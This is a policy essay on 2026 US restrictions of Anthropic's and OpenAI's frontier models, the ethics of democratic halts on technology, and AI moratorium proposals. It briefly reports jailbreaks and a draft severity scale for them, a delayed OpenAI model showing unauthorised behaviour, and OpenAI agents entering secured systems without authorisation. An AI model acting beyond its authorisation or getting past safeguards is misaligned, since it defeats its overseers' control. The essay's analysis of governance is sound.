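Anthropic's senior technical staff met Commerce officials in Washington on 15 June to negotiate. Three days later, Lutnick received a letter from Congress with questions about what seemed a significant new use of export controls on AI (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

He eased the restrictions in stages. On 26 June he told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to supply Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported that the exemption covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic, so Anthropic's foreign engineers could work on the model again. About 100 organisations regained access, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Reddie (2026) describes them as major American firms and government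 agencies.

For a few days, Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, was available while Fable 5, the public version, stayed off. This makes sense if officials cared most about who was using the technology, since they could vet a hundred organisations but not the hundreds of millions of people who, by Anthropic's count, had access to Fable 5. It also left federal agencies with a model of this class while ordinary users had none, although Anthropic had never offered Mythos 5 to the public.

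On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, citing a new evaluation of the risk that they would be diverted, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 no longer legally required a licence either, but Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on restoring the model to the rest of its domestic and international partners.

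The exact terms of the settlement are uncertain. According to Engadget, the Financial Times reported that Lutnick had lifted the ban on Fable 5 after Anthropic "agreed to proactively detect and address security risks associated with the models". Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick had written in an earlier letter that the company would work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but he did not elaborate. Working with the government on "releases" could mean anything from giving advance notice to promising not to launch without consent.

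Anthropic published its own commitments along with the news. It promised to give officials early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, assign staff to help government testers, provide computing power for government research, and quickly report serious jailbreaks. It described these partly as a continuation of earlier work and did not call them conditions. Even if they were not formal conditions, Anthropic would have had trouble refusing them while negotiating for the return of its flagship product.

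Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft rates a jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account of the facts, Amazon's technique would score low on the first two measures. It might score high on the last, because a simple rewording is easy to discover. If officials and Anthropic had agreed on such a scale before June, they could at least have argued about the scores. Anthropic says that governments had no agreed standard for when to act.

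### The staged release of GPT-5.6

The government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 while its restrictions on Anthropic were still in place. On 25 June Axios reported that the request came from two White House offices, the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the Office of the National Cyber Director. Both wanted the model to go first only to government-approved partners. Axios' source said officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability and they wanted to be sure the safeguards were adequate. On 24 June Lutnick spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and reportedly wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved the model.

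Sacks had defended the Fable order by pointing to a particular defect, which Anthropic could repair. The reported trigger for the GPT-5.6 restriction was instead the model's general level of ability, which no patch would remove. OpenAI could improve its safeguards and submit to more tests, but only officials could decide when these were enough.

Altman's reported remark about approval "customer by customer", which Stan repeats, is second-hand because it comes from a report in The Information. OpenAI's public language was milder when it began the preview on 26 June. It described its first customers as trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". A company can share a list of customers without asking anyone to approve it, so the two versions describe quite different amounts of government control. An unnamed source in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets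 the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos* went further than Altman and said Washington had cautioned OpenAI against releasing the model without approval.

Altman wrote publicly that OpenAI had planned an open launch but was offering a limited preview instead because the government had asked, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). OpenAI added that this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from users and from the people who defend computer systems. Companies were also unsure which agency was in charge, as Gold noted in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (2026), because the White House had made the request to OpenAI and the Commerce Department had issued the order to Anthropic.

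On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had approved a broad launch by OpenAI after further tests by CAISI and meetings with officials. OpenAI announced that night that GPT-5.6 would go public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. The White House denied having approved the launch. "No such permission is required or granted," an official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026), adding that the timing and scope of releases were entirely up to the companies and that any testing was voluntary. The official also said the executive order of 2 June barred mandatory licensing, which overstates what the order's text supports.

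A week earlier, Lutnick had written on X that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". That does not quite contradict the White House's denial, though critics could fairly compare the two statements. Fable 5 was under a formal licence requirement, so Anthropic needed the Commerce Department to act before foreigners could use it. No published order imposed such a requirement on GPT-5.6.

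### Is this de facto licensing?

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, makes the fullest case that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing regime. Its vice president for technology policy, Adam Conner, argues that the administration now decides what standards a frontier model must meet, who gets it early, and when the public may have it, all without authority from Congress. He accepts that no single step amounts to licensing and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. But he argues that the shutdown of 12 June made every later request harder to decline. Officials don't need to threaten anyone, because a two-week delay harms a company much less than losing a product within hours.

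Semafor similarly saw Lutnick's letter of 26 June as the beginning of a regime of government control over frontier releases. Some free-market critics are just as worried. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, quoted by Just Security, called the June order a significant step towards centralised control of advanced computing, though he also blamed Anthropic for inviting regulation. Brad Carson, who leads a political group campaigning for AI safety, told CNN that the government should be able to recall dangerous models but that its approach was "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless".

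There are reasonable objections to the label "de facto licensing". The order against Anthropic was formal licensing under export law, so calling it de facto confuses a formal requirement with an informal one. The remaining examples are mainly GPT-5.6 and, less well documented, the objection to Mythos in April, which are not much evidence for a system. It is also unclear whether fear explains OpenAI's behaviour. Axios' source said that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic's models went offline. A developer may also want government testers to examine a risky model, since a launch that leads to a serious attack would be bad for business.

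Sacks's own account weakens the objection that no company has suffered for declining a request. He wrote that officials asked Amodei to fix or withdraw Fable 5, that Amodei refused, and that a binding order followed. This account is the administration's best defence of the order, because it makes the controls a last resort. But it also gives other companies good reason to doubt that later requests are optional. If Sacks was wrong about the refusal, that reason disappears, along with much of the justification for acting so abruptly.

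The label fits GPT-5.6 if Altman's reported words were accurate, because OpenAI then waited for an approval that no law required. One two-week delay is not yet enough evidence to apply it to American AI policy as a whole. The review framework that the administration reportedly finished in August might settle the matter, but it is not public. The public apparently also lacks Amazon's report, the evaluation that led Lutnick to lift the controls, the details of Anthropic's promises about future releases, and the tests that GPT-5.6 had to pass. The most useful missing fact is whether officials turned away any customer OpenAI had proposed. If they did, the government was granting permission, even if the White House describes it differently.

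## What gives a democracy the right to halt a technology?

American officials restricted or delayed several AI models in 2026, though Congress had not voted on whether they should have that power. Congress could grant it by law, but that would not settle whether the power is justified, because legislatures sometimes pass unjust laws. Supporters argue first from the need to protect people whom a technology endangers. Opponents respond that delay also harms people, and they doubt that officials or voters can judge the danger well.

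### The people who bear the risk

Risk analysts usually multiply the probability of a harm by its size. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson thinks this omits much of what matters morally. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), he imagines a gas leak at a chemical factory. The only qualified repairman could stop it, but he would have a 90 percent chance of dying. The alternative is to vent the gas, which would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. Venting would kill ten people on average and sending the repairman would kill 0.9, so by this calculation the repairman should go. Hansson says a rational person could still refuse to send him, because it may be unfair to place so much of the danger on one man.

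It also matters who chose the risk. Risking your own life to get rich is different from risking a stranger's. Hansson gives the example of a polluting factory whose economic benefits to Sweden as a whole outweigh its health risks. A national total doesn't show that the factory's neighbours bear all of those risks and get only a small share of the money.

The developer of a powerful AI model is in much the same position as the factory. It earns the revenue, while a patient whose hospital loses its records in a cyberattack may never have used the model that helped the attacker. *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) suggests sorting people by whether they are exposed to a risk, benefit from it or decide on it, and looking for troubling combinations. A company that releases a dangerous model on its own judgment both benefits and decides, while the patient does neither.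 Public authority over the release would give the patient some say. But a government that blocks a model for others and keeps using it also benefits and decides, so Hansson's method counts against state monopoly too.

This claim cannot amount to a veto. A ban on imposing any risk would stop everyone from driving through a town, and requiring consent from every exposed person would let people block one another, creating what Hansson calls "a society of stalemates". He proposes that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, but that this right can be overridden when the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that also benefits the exposed person. Road traffic roughly fits, since most people who risk being hit by a car also benefit from cars and lorries.

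A vote is a natural but imperfect substitute for individual consent. It gives each exposed person a say without a veto, but the outvoted minority still bears the risk. Hansson's premise does not strictly require voting, because a wise panel of experts could perhaps design a fair system. He distrusts that solution, however. In lecture slides on the website of KTH, a Stockholm university, he lists as a "myth" the belief that experts rather than laymen should make decisions about risk. Experts have been wrong before, and for an outsider, the chance that they are wrong again may be most of the danger.

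### Harm to others, and harm that lasts

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill made the classic argument that society may coerce a person to prevent harm to others, but not merely for that person's own good. This principle would allow a government to stop a model that helps people attack a water supply, but not to stop a chatbot because its users might become lazy.

Mill's principle is harder to apply when someone else does the harm, as when a criminal uses a developer's model to commit a crime. Mill discussed a similar case, the sale of poisons, which can be used for murder but also have innocent uses. He preferred requiring sellers to record who bought them to banning the sale. He also warned that the power to prevent crime is easier for governments to abuse than the power to punish it, because almost any freedom could make some crime easier.

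A general-purpose AI model fits that warning well. On Mill's view, officials should try the mildest measure that works, such as checking customers' identities, before they refuse a release. But a register of buyers works by making them afraid of being caught, so it will do little to deter an attacker in a country that protects him, and nothing to deter a model that acts without instructions.

Some harms are also permanent. An official can reverse a refusal, but nobody can recall a pathogen or a model whose weights thousands of people have downloaded. Averages are a poor guide to such harms. Hansson accepts them for road safety, where a compulsory seat-belt law might reliably reduce deaths from 400 a year to 300. They are less useful for a nuclear war, because fewer deaths in later years would not make up for it.

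Permanence also affects how much evidence a government needs. Hansson imagines opening a revolver and finding it empty. He might say he knows it is unloaded, and still object if someone pointed it at his head and asked to pull the trigger. When the stakes are high enough, it is reasonable to act on a suspicion that falls short of scientific proof.

Delay can also do permanent harm, as when a patient dies waiting for a treatment. Some releases, moreover, can be reversed. Anthropic was able to switch off Fable 5 within hours because the model ran on servers it controlled. Permanence is therefore a much stronger argument against publishing weights than against offering a model online, although even a model that runs for one day could help someone do lasting damage.

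### When companies refuse on their own

Even if governments cannot refuse deployment, companies sometimes will. In late September 2026, OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Beaumont's *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

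This seems to have been a sensible decision, and it is some evidence that a public power isn't needed. OpenAI knew its model better than any agency did, and it acted without a statute or a court case. But OpenAI also set the standard and judged whether the model met it, and it can lower the standard if a competitor pulls ahead. People who think the standard is too low have nobody to appeal to.

In its June blueprint for federal law, OpenAI says that representative government, not companies alone, should decide how society manages the risks of frontier AI (reproduced in Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). The blueprint would require the government to test each frontier model before release. But Khan points out that the testers could not block a release, and that a developer could go ahead if the testers missed their deadline. Companies would therefore still decide whether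 to release their models, although the public would know more about the danger.

Amodei's proposal, by contrast, would give the government the final decision. According to Axios, he compared frontier models to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, and wanted them to be tested with similar rigour.

A middle course is to let companies release what they like and make them pay for the damage. OpenAI's blueprint includes liability for severe harms, though Khan notes that it states this only as a principle. Liability gives a company a reason to be careful without requiring an official to understand the model. But the company pays only after the harm, and only as much as it can afford, so a developer worth $50 billion has no more financial reason to avoid a $500 billion disaster than a $50 billion one.

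### The case for letting releases go ahead

Delaying a technology can also harm people. A model that finds flaws in hospital software or speeds up the search for a drug may save lives that would be lost if a cautious government held it back. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein developed this point in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argued that a strict rule against doing anything that might cause serious harm forbids every option, including doing nothing, and that people think such a rule gives clear advice only because they have noticed some dangers and overlooked others.

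In the dispute over Mythos, for example, "be cautious" could have meant keeping the model from attackers or giving it to more defenders. Sunstein still accepted a narrower principle that lets governments act without waiting for proof when nobody can estimate the probability of a catastrophe, provided that regulators also weigh the downsides of the precautions. A supporter of refusal can accept all of this and argue that a few AI models could cause such catastrophes.

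Adam Thierer, who criticised the June order against Anthropic, puts the burden of proof on officials. In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) he argued that people should be free by default to try new technologies and society should deal with problems as they arise. Inventors and regulators are both bad at predicting what a technology will be good for, so a regulator who demands proof of safety in advance will block uses that nobody has thought of yet. He makes an exception when there is a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm.

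That exception leaves room for some refusals. Thierer's main disagreement with supporters of licensing is over who bears the burden of proof. They can reply that trial and error works only if people survive the errors and notice them. This argument is persuasive for a model that could help design a pathogen, but much less so for one that gives poor legal advice. Thierer could answer that if officials must cite a potential catastrophe to justify a refusal, they will learn to exaggerate the risks.

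### A worked example

A simple formula shows what both sides have to estimate. Let *p* be the probability that releasing a model now leads to a disaster, *L* the loss if it does, and *r* the share of that risk which waiting would remove. Let *B* be the model's benefit to the public per month and *t* the number of months of delay. Refusal pays when

*p* × *L* × *r* > *B* × *t*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that *p* is 2 percent, a three-month delay would halve the risk, and the public gains $200 million a month from the model. The delay would then cost the public $600 million.

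| Loss if the disaster happens | Expected loss avoided by waiting | Cost of waiting | Does refusal pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $10 million | $600 million | No |
| $10 billion | $100 million | $600 million | No |
| $60 billion | $600 million | $600 million | Break-even |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $600 million | Yes |

With a possible loss of $1 billion, the delay costs 60 times as much as it saves. At $100 billion, the same delay is worthwhile, though not by much. If *p* is 1 percent, the delay saves only $500 million even at $100 billion, which is less than it costs. But nobody can measure the probability of an unprecedented event precisely enough to tell 1 percent from 2 percent, so two honest officials could reach opposite answers.

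The value of *r* depends on what happens during the delay. If the developer fixes a known flaw, *r* may be high. If officials only hold the model back, or a competitor releases an equally dangerous one the next week, *r* may be close to zero, in which case no loss is large enough to justify waiting.

The length of the delay also matters. Suppose there is a 2 percent risk of a $100 billion loss, and the first month of delay removes 30 percent of that risk, the second 15 percent and the third 5 percent. Those months reduce the expected loss by $600 million, $300 million and $100 million. If each month costs $200 million, the full three-month delay is still worth more than it costs, but the government should have stopped after two months because the third costs more than it saves.

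The formula doesn't account for who gains and who suffers, so it would justify sending Hansson's repairman to his death. It treats a loss that ends a society as just a large number. *B* has to include the disasters that the model would have prevented, even though they don't appear in a company's sales figures. The formula also leaves out the risk of creating a power to refuse, which a later government might use against a critic. Someone also has to choose the numbers, and when experts disagree about *p*, that choice is partly political.

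### Cambridge, Massachusetts, 1976–77

The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, faced such a disagreement over recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. Some scientists feared that altered bacteria could escape from a laboratory and make people ill. Biologists voluntarily put off certain experiments in 1974 and met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 to discuss how to continue safely. *The Insights of Radical Science in the CRISPR Gene-Editing Era* (Botelho, 2019) reports that scholars of science have long criticised that meeting as insular self-regulation. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, issued guidelines that graded laboratory containment from P1, the loosest, to P4, the strictest.

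When Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory, it announced a public meeting in the classified section of a local newspaper (Scheffler, 2025, *Asilomar Goes Underground*). The notice mentioned renovation but not recombinant DNA, and few people came. Then a weekly paper ran a cover story headed "Biohazards at Harvard", and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, called hearings that overflowed city hall.

In July the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month halt. Scheffler writes that it covered all recombinant-DNA work in the city. But *Current Opinion*, published that year by the left-wing scientists' group Science for the People, describes a "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments only. Time's *DOOMSDAY* reported in 1977 that Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had agreed, at the council's request, to halt P3 research. The narrower halt is more likely, since both reports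 of it date from the time.

If Time reported it correctly, the moratorium was formally a request, like the one the Trump administration made to OpenAI in 2026. The universities may not have felt free to decline, because Massachusetts cities had broad powers to prevent activities that might harm public health. But the council made its request in public, by a recorded vote and for a stated period.

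The council also asked for a review board. In an August 1976 letter, the city manager, James Sullivan, explained how he had chosen its members (City of Cambridge, 1976). He rejected a mix of supporters, opponents and neutral residents because the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. He also rejected a panel of scientists because the dispute was among scientists, and he doubted he could find knowledgeable ones without preconceived views. He instead appointed residents, including a nurse, a structural engineer, a specialist in infectious disease and a former mayor. They could hire scientific consultants and ask for the laboratory plans.

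The board heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*, while the council extended the halt by three months. Scheffler writes that the board wanted proof "beyond all reasonable doubt" that the research was safe for the city. Taken literally, that standard would have stopped almost any new technology. But in January 1977, the board unanimously recommended allowing the research under rules slightly stricter than the federal ones.

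In February, the council voted down Vellucci's proposal for a complete ban and then unanimously adopted the board's recommendations, with Vellucci voting in favour (Dalton, *City Council Approves DNA Research*). The new ordinance banned P4 work and created a five-member committee to oversee the laboratories.

A common objection to democratic control is that majorities misjudge unfamiliar risks. Sunstein has also argued that people who can vividly imagine a disaster tend to ignore how unlikely it is. In Cambridge, Vellucci talked of Frankenstein, and a residents' committee argued that nuclear weapons would at least kill quickly. Yet ordinary residents who spent months studying the evidence reached a moderate conclusion. The Harvard Crimson reported that George Wald and Matthew Meselson, Harvard scientists on opposite sides of the dispute, both praised their work. Vellucci may also have had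 other motives, since he liked to provoke Harvard and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard, but he could not dictate the outcome.

Still, a board that listens for 75 hours is not much like a typical majority, so the case is better evidence for careful public inquiry than for following opinion polls. The inquiry was also incomplete. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who took part in the early research, later said the fears were both overblown and "under blown", because the debate was almost entirely about accidents and neglected deliberate misuse.

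The rules also hindered local research. The MIT virologist David Baltimore complained that the city forbade research he wanted to do, even though federal rules allowed it. Harvard biologists had to borrow laboratory space elsewhere. One of them, Walter Gilbert, took important cloning experiments to Porton Down, a British biological warfare laboratory, because he feared delays at home. The council knew its power was limited. One member, Barbara Ackermann, said that if scientists could not do the research in their laboratories, they would do it "in their basements in Belmont", a nearby town.

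The restrictions did not drive the new biotechnology industry away. When Biogen was looking for an American site in 1980, its managers preferred Cambridge partly because the dispute there was settled, while the outcome in neighbouring towns was still uncertain. Another firm, the Genetics Institute, gave up on Somerville, which had no rules and seemed ready to ban the work. Feldman and Lowe (2008), in *Consensus from Controversy*, conclude that the strict ordinance helped keep the industry in Cambridge. The ordinance was only part of the reason, because Biogen's advisers also considered it essential to be near MIT or Harvard.

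AI companies might also prefer a strict rule to an unpredictable one. But a six-month inquiry would hurt them far more than it hurt two universities, because competitors might make their model obsolete before the inquiry ended.

### People without a vote

Ackermann's remark about Belmont raises the question of who should count as the public. Daniel Branton, who chaired Harvard's biohazards committee, had argued that the danger was not local, since visitors came to Harvard from everywhere and an escaped organism could threaten the whole world. This was a fair challenge to Cambridge's authority, because the city's voters could not speak for the world, though Harvard could not either.

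When the US government cut off access to Anthropic's models in June, allied governments lost access too, and their citizens could not vote out anyone responsible. Those citizens would not have had a vote on releasing the models either, and either decision can harm a foreign hospital. American elections therefore give Americans a say in the risks they face but do little for people elsewhere.

A country that loses access to an American model can look for another supplier, but it cannot opt out of an attack. In practice, other suppliers may be hard to find, because so few countries have companies that can build a comparable model. A government that refuses a release should at least count the benefits and losses to other countries and let their governments object. The June directive did nearly the opposite by treating foreigners only as a source of danger.

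### Power that nobody controls

The philosopher Philip Pettit offers a reason to worry about a power to refuse deployment even when officials use it well. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argued that people are unfree when someone else can interfere in their lives at will, a condition he calls domination. A slave with a kind master may do as he pleases all day, but only because the master allows it.

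If a Commerce Secretary could block any model without giving reasons, AI companies would depend on his goodwill even if he blocked only dangerous models and never made a mistake. A prudent chief executive would flatter him, avoid criticising his party and agree to requests that have nothing to do with safety. Anthropic was in a similar position in late June, when it needed Lutnick to lift the controls on its models.

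Pettit applies the idea of domination to private power as well, so his argument does not favour leaving the decision to companies. A developer that can expose the public to serious danger as it sees fit also has power that the public does not control. The remedy is for the law to control the company and for citizens to control the law, through elections and the ability to contest particular decisions.

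Other philosophers, including Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, think the probability of interference matters more than the possibility. They would say that a power takes away little freedom if the official who holds it will almost certainly never abuse it. On that view, a well-run discretionary system would be more acceptable than Pettit allows. But the power will remain after the official leaves, and nobody can be almost certain that whoever holds the post in ten years won't abuse it.

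Even Cambridge fell short of Pettit's standard, although its council answered to voters and its board explained its conclusions. Scheffler recounts that when a company challenged another of the city's safety rules in the mid-1980s, the highest court in Massachusetts held that local health authorities had no duty to state their reasons. The city's openness in 1976 was therefore partly a choice, and a later council might have chosen differently.

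### Public opinion and a public decision

Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly. The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans. Roughly a quarter chose "about right" and 8 percent chose "too slow", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About eight in ten said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control.

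These answers do not show support for a power of refusal. Someone might want companies to train new models more slowly without wanting officials to decide which finished ones go on sale. Keeping AI "under human control" is also easy to support because the question mentions no drawback. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported another September poll, in which Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

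People also have little confidence in those who would use the power. In the AP-NORC poll, 31 percent approved of how President Trump was handling AI, and 39 percent trusted neither party to do a good job. Nearly two-thirds of Americans in CBS polling thought government policy would probably not ensure the appropriate use of AI, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Someone can want the government to have the power to halt AI and still distrust the officials who would use it, so a poll showing support for that power does not show whom the public would trust with it.

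Elections give a stronger mandate, though still a vague one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice in the November midterms. Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress. But the poll question combined AI with data centres, which some communities oppose because of their electricity bills. Unlike local ballot measures on data centres, the midterms also put no specific proposal to voters.

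A legislature can turn that vague mandate into a decision. Its members have to agree on a text, defend it in public and vote on the record, and the resulting rule applies to companies they like as well as those they dislike. Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan is already reworking the FRONTIER Act and may advance it without her Republican co-author. Even a narrow partisan majority would give the power a better democratic basis than a letter from one official, although the next majority might quickly repeal the law.

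The administration has some democratic authority of its own, because voters elected Trump and Lutnick serves under him. But voters did not know when they elected Trump that either man would decide which AI models they could use, and Congress did not write its export laws with chatbots in mind. Voters also struggle to judge the government's new model reviews. CBS News reports that neither the administration nor the companies have to publish the results or say which companies took part.

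This does not mean Congress should vote on each model, which would be too slow and would let a majority punish an unpopular company as easily as a president could. Cambridge divided the work more sensibly. Its elected councillors debated the danger, rejected a ban and wrote the rules, then left a small committee to apply them to particular laboratories.

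## What do moratorium proposals ask for, and who could end the halt?

Cambridge's moratorium on recombinant DNA research had an end date, and the council that asked for it could also lift it. Proposals to halt AI cover a whole country or the whole world, and most contain more about what should stop than about who could restart it.

### From a pause to a prohibition

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter called "Pause Giant AI Experiments". Senator Bernie Sanders later quoted it in the findings of a U.S. Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The signatories, who included Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause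 to be public and verifiable, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't act quickly. But they did not explain how anyone would verify the pause, and they gave nobody the job of ending it after the six-month minimum. No leading lab announced a pause, and in July Musk launched his own AI company, xAI.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a one-sentence statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly every mental task. Its signatories would lift the ban only with broad agreement among scientists that superintelligence can be built safely and kept under control, and with "strong public buy-in". One signatory stressed in Asia Times that this was a call for a global ban, unlike the temporary pause proposed in 2023. The statement names no authority to impose the ban or to judge whether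 the two conditions have been met. That omission probably made the statement easier to sign, but any law based on it would have to name those authorities.

### A draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty article by article and borrows heavily from arms control. It comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that studies the dangers of superintelligence. An earlier proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), drew on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

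The MIRI draft would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would need no permission. The upper limit is a hundredth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold for a frontier model. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the draft's limit. People could keep using those models but could not retrain them on a large scale. The draft would therefore leave most current products on sale and stop work on their successors, which is almost the reverse of refusing deployment.

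It would also ban some research, because better algorithms would weaken a limit on computation alone. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that such improvements cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. Eventually, ordinary consumer computers would be powerful enough for dangerous AI.

An executive council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would govern the treaty by consensus. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the restrictions, including years of success in making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend, agreement among experts that the methods work, and strong controls on misuse. They think this may take decades and leave the details open. Because the council needs consensus to change policy, either government could prolong the halt by withholding its consent. Either might also end it by withdrawing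 from the treaty, so the draft restricts sales of chip-making equipment even between members.

Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would mean giving up useful AI, ending the United States' lead and creating some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They also say that no government currently has the political will to adopt it.

### Asking for brakes

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for slowing automated AI research. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog thezvi, reproduces the full text. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the letter does not call for a stop or a pause. The letter leaves open when the tools would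 be used, for how long, and who would decide.

Fortune (2026) called the letter's wording careful and slightly vague, which may explain why Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed it. Nate Soares of MIRI thought the letter was much too soft. He argued that a bridge would close immediately if engineers disagreed as widely about whether it would collapse. An OpenAI employee who signed as viemccoy had the opposite worry and promised to resist "endless unachievable gates to proceed".

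### Bills to ban superintelligence

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill on 3 September. The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* describes a permanent ban on developing or deploying superintelligence and a temporary pause on advanced AI. The pause would last until a new cabinet-level agency was running and had set rules and a process for reviewing models. A company that broke the law would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", and a person could go to prison for up to 20 years.

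The definition of superintelligence could make the ban much broader than its name suggests. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes any system that matches human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. A lawyer could argue that some models on sale already qualify. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists other criteria, such as the ability to speed up AI research or to enter secured computer systems without authorisation. OpenAI's agents did the latter in July. The new agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, so a court might have to decide whether the law required a company to delete its main product.

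Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that the sponsors had not released the bill's full text when they announced it, and that its support was unclear. The sponsors introduced it in both houses later that month, according to Crowell & Moring. Representative Ro Khanna, a co-sponsor, reportedly plans a separate bill to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, until Congress puts a list of safeguards in place.

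The Sanders-Casar bill will expire when the current Congress ends in January, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then hold 56 Senate seats, according to Lau and colleagues. They would still need Republican votes to reach the 60 that most bills require, and even more to override a presidential veto.

### Halts on data centres

In March, Sanders had instead proposed the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, which would ban building or upgrading AI data centres. Construction could resume only after Congress passed laws ensuring that federal officials approve AI products before release, that workers share the gains, and that new data centres do not raise electricity bills or worsen climate change. One of those laws would also have to expressly end the moratorium. A later Congress could repeal the act without meeting any of these conditions, but construction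 would stay illegal for as long as Congress was deadlocked.

Local voters have gone further than Congress. On 3 November 2026, communities in ten states voted on 41 measures and favoured new limits or requirements in 40, according to The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Other counts range up to 47, the figure Slade, Stockton and colleagues give in *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson*, an article from an advocacy outlet. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected compulsory public hearings on large industrial projects, as Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reported. The votes were all local, although The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) described them in its headline as ten states voting for bans. Only about 266,000 people took part, by Slade and colleagues'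 count.

Many of the measures were also milder than bans. A common type caps a data centre's electrical demand at 25 megawatts, and some communities adopted moratoria of about 180 days to allow time to write rules. Urbana and Hubbard in Ohio chose outright bans, each with more than 75 percent of the vote. A Kansas measure places a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it.

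Few of these voters were judging the safety of AI models. Jamil Davis, who canvassed in northern Florida, said in Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) that people kept bringing up utility bills and data centres. The National Law Review lists power, water, noise and land use as the main concerns. A town's ban on new data centres doesn't stop a company from training a dangerous model in an existing one. Local halts could even help companies that have already built, because state laws often protect approved projects and existing data centres may command higher rents if new ones become scarce. These halts might slow AI development over several years, but only if enough towns and countries refuse new data centres.

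But these measures are clearer democratic decisions than the national proposals, because voters approved a specific text. For the Kansas ban and the 180-day moratoria, voters also knew how the halt would end.

| Proposal | What stops | Who decides | What ends the halt | How anyone checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, 2023 | Training beyond GPT-4 | AI labs, or governments if labs don't act | Unstated, after a six-month minimum | No method given |
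| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Unstated | Scientific consensus and public buy-in | No method given |
| MIRI draft treaty, 2025 | Training above 10^24 operations, and some research | United States and China | Joint decision once the dangers have passed | Chip register, inspections, monitoring, informants |
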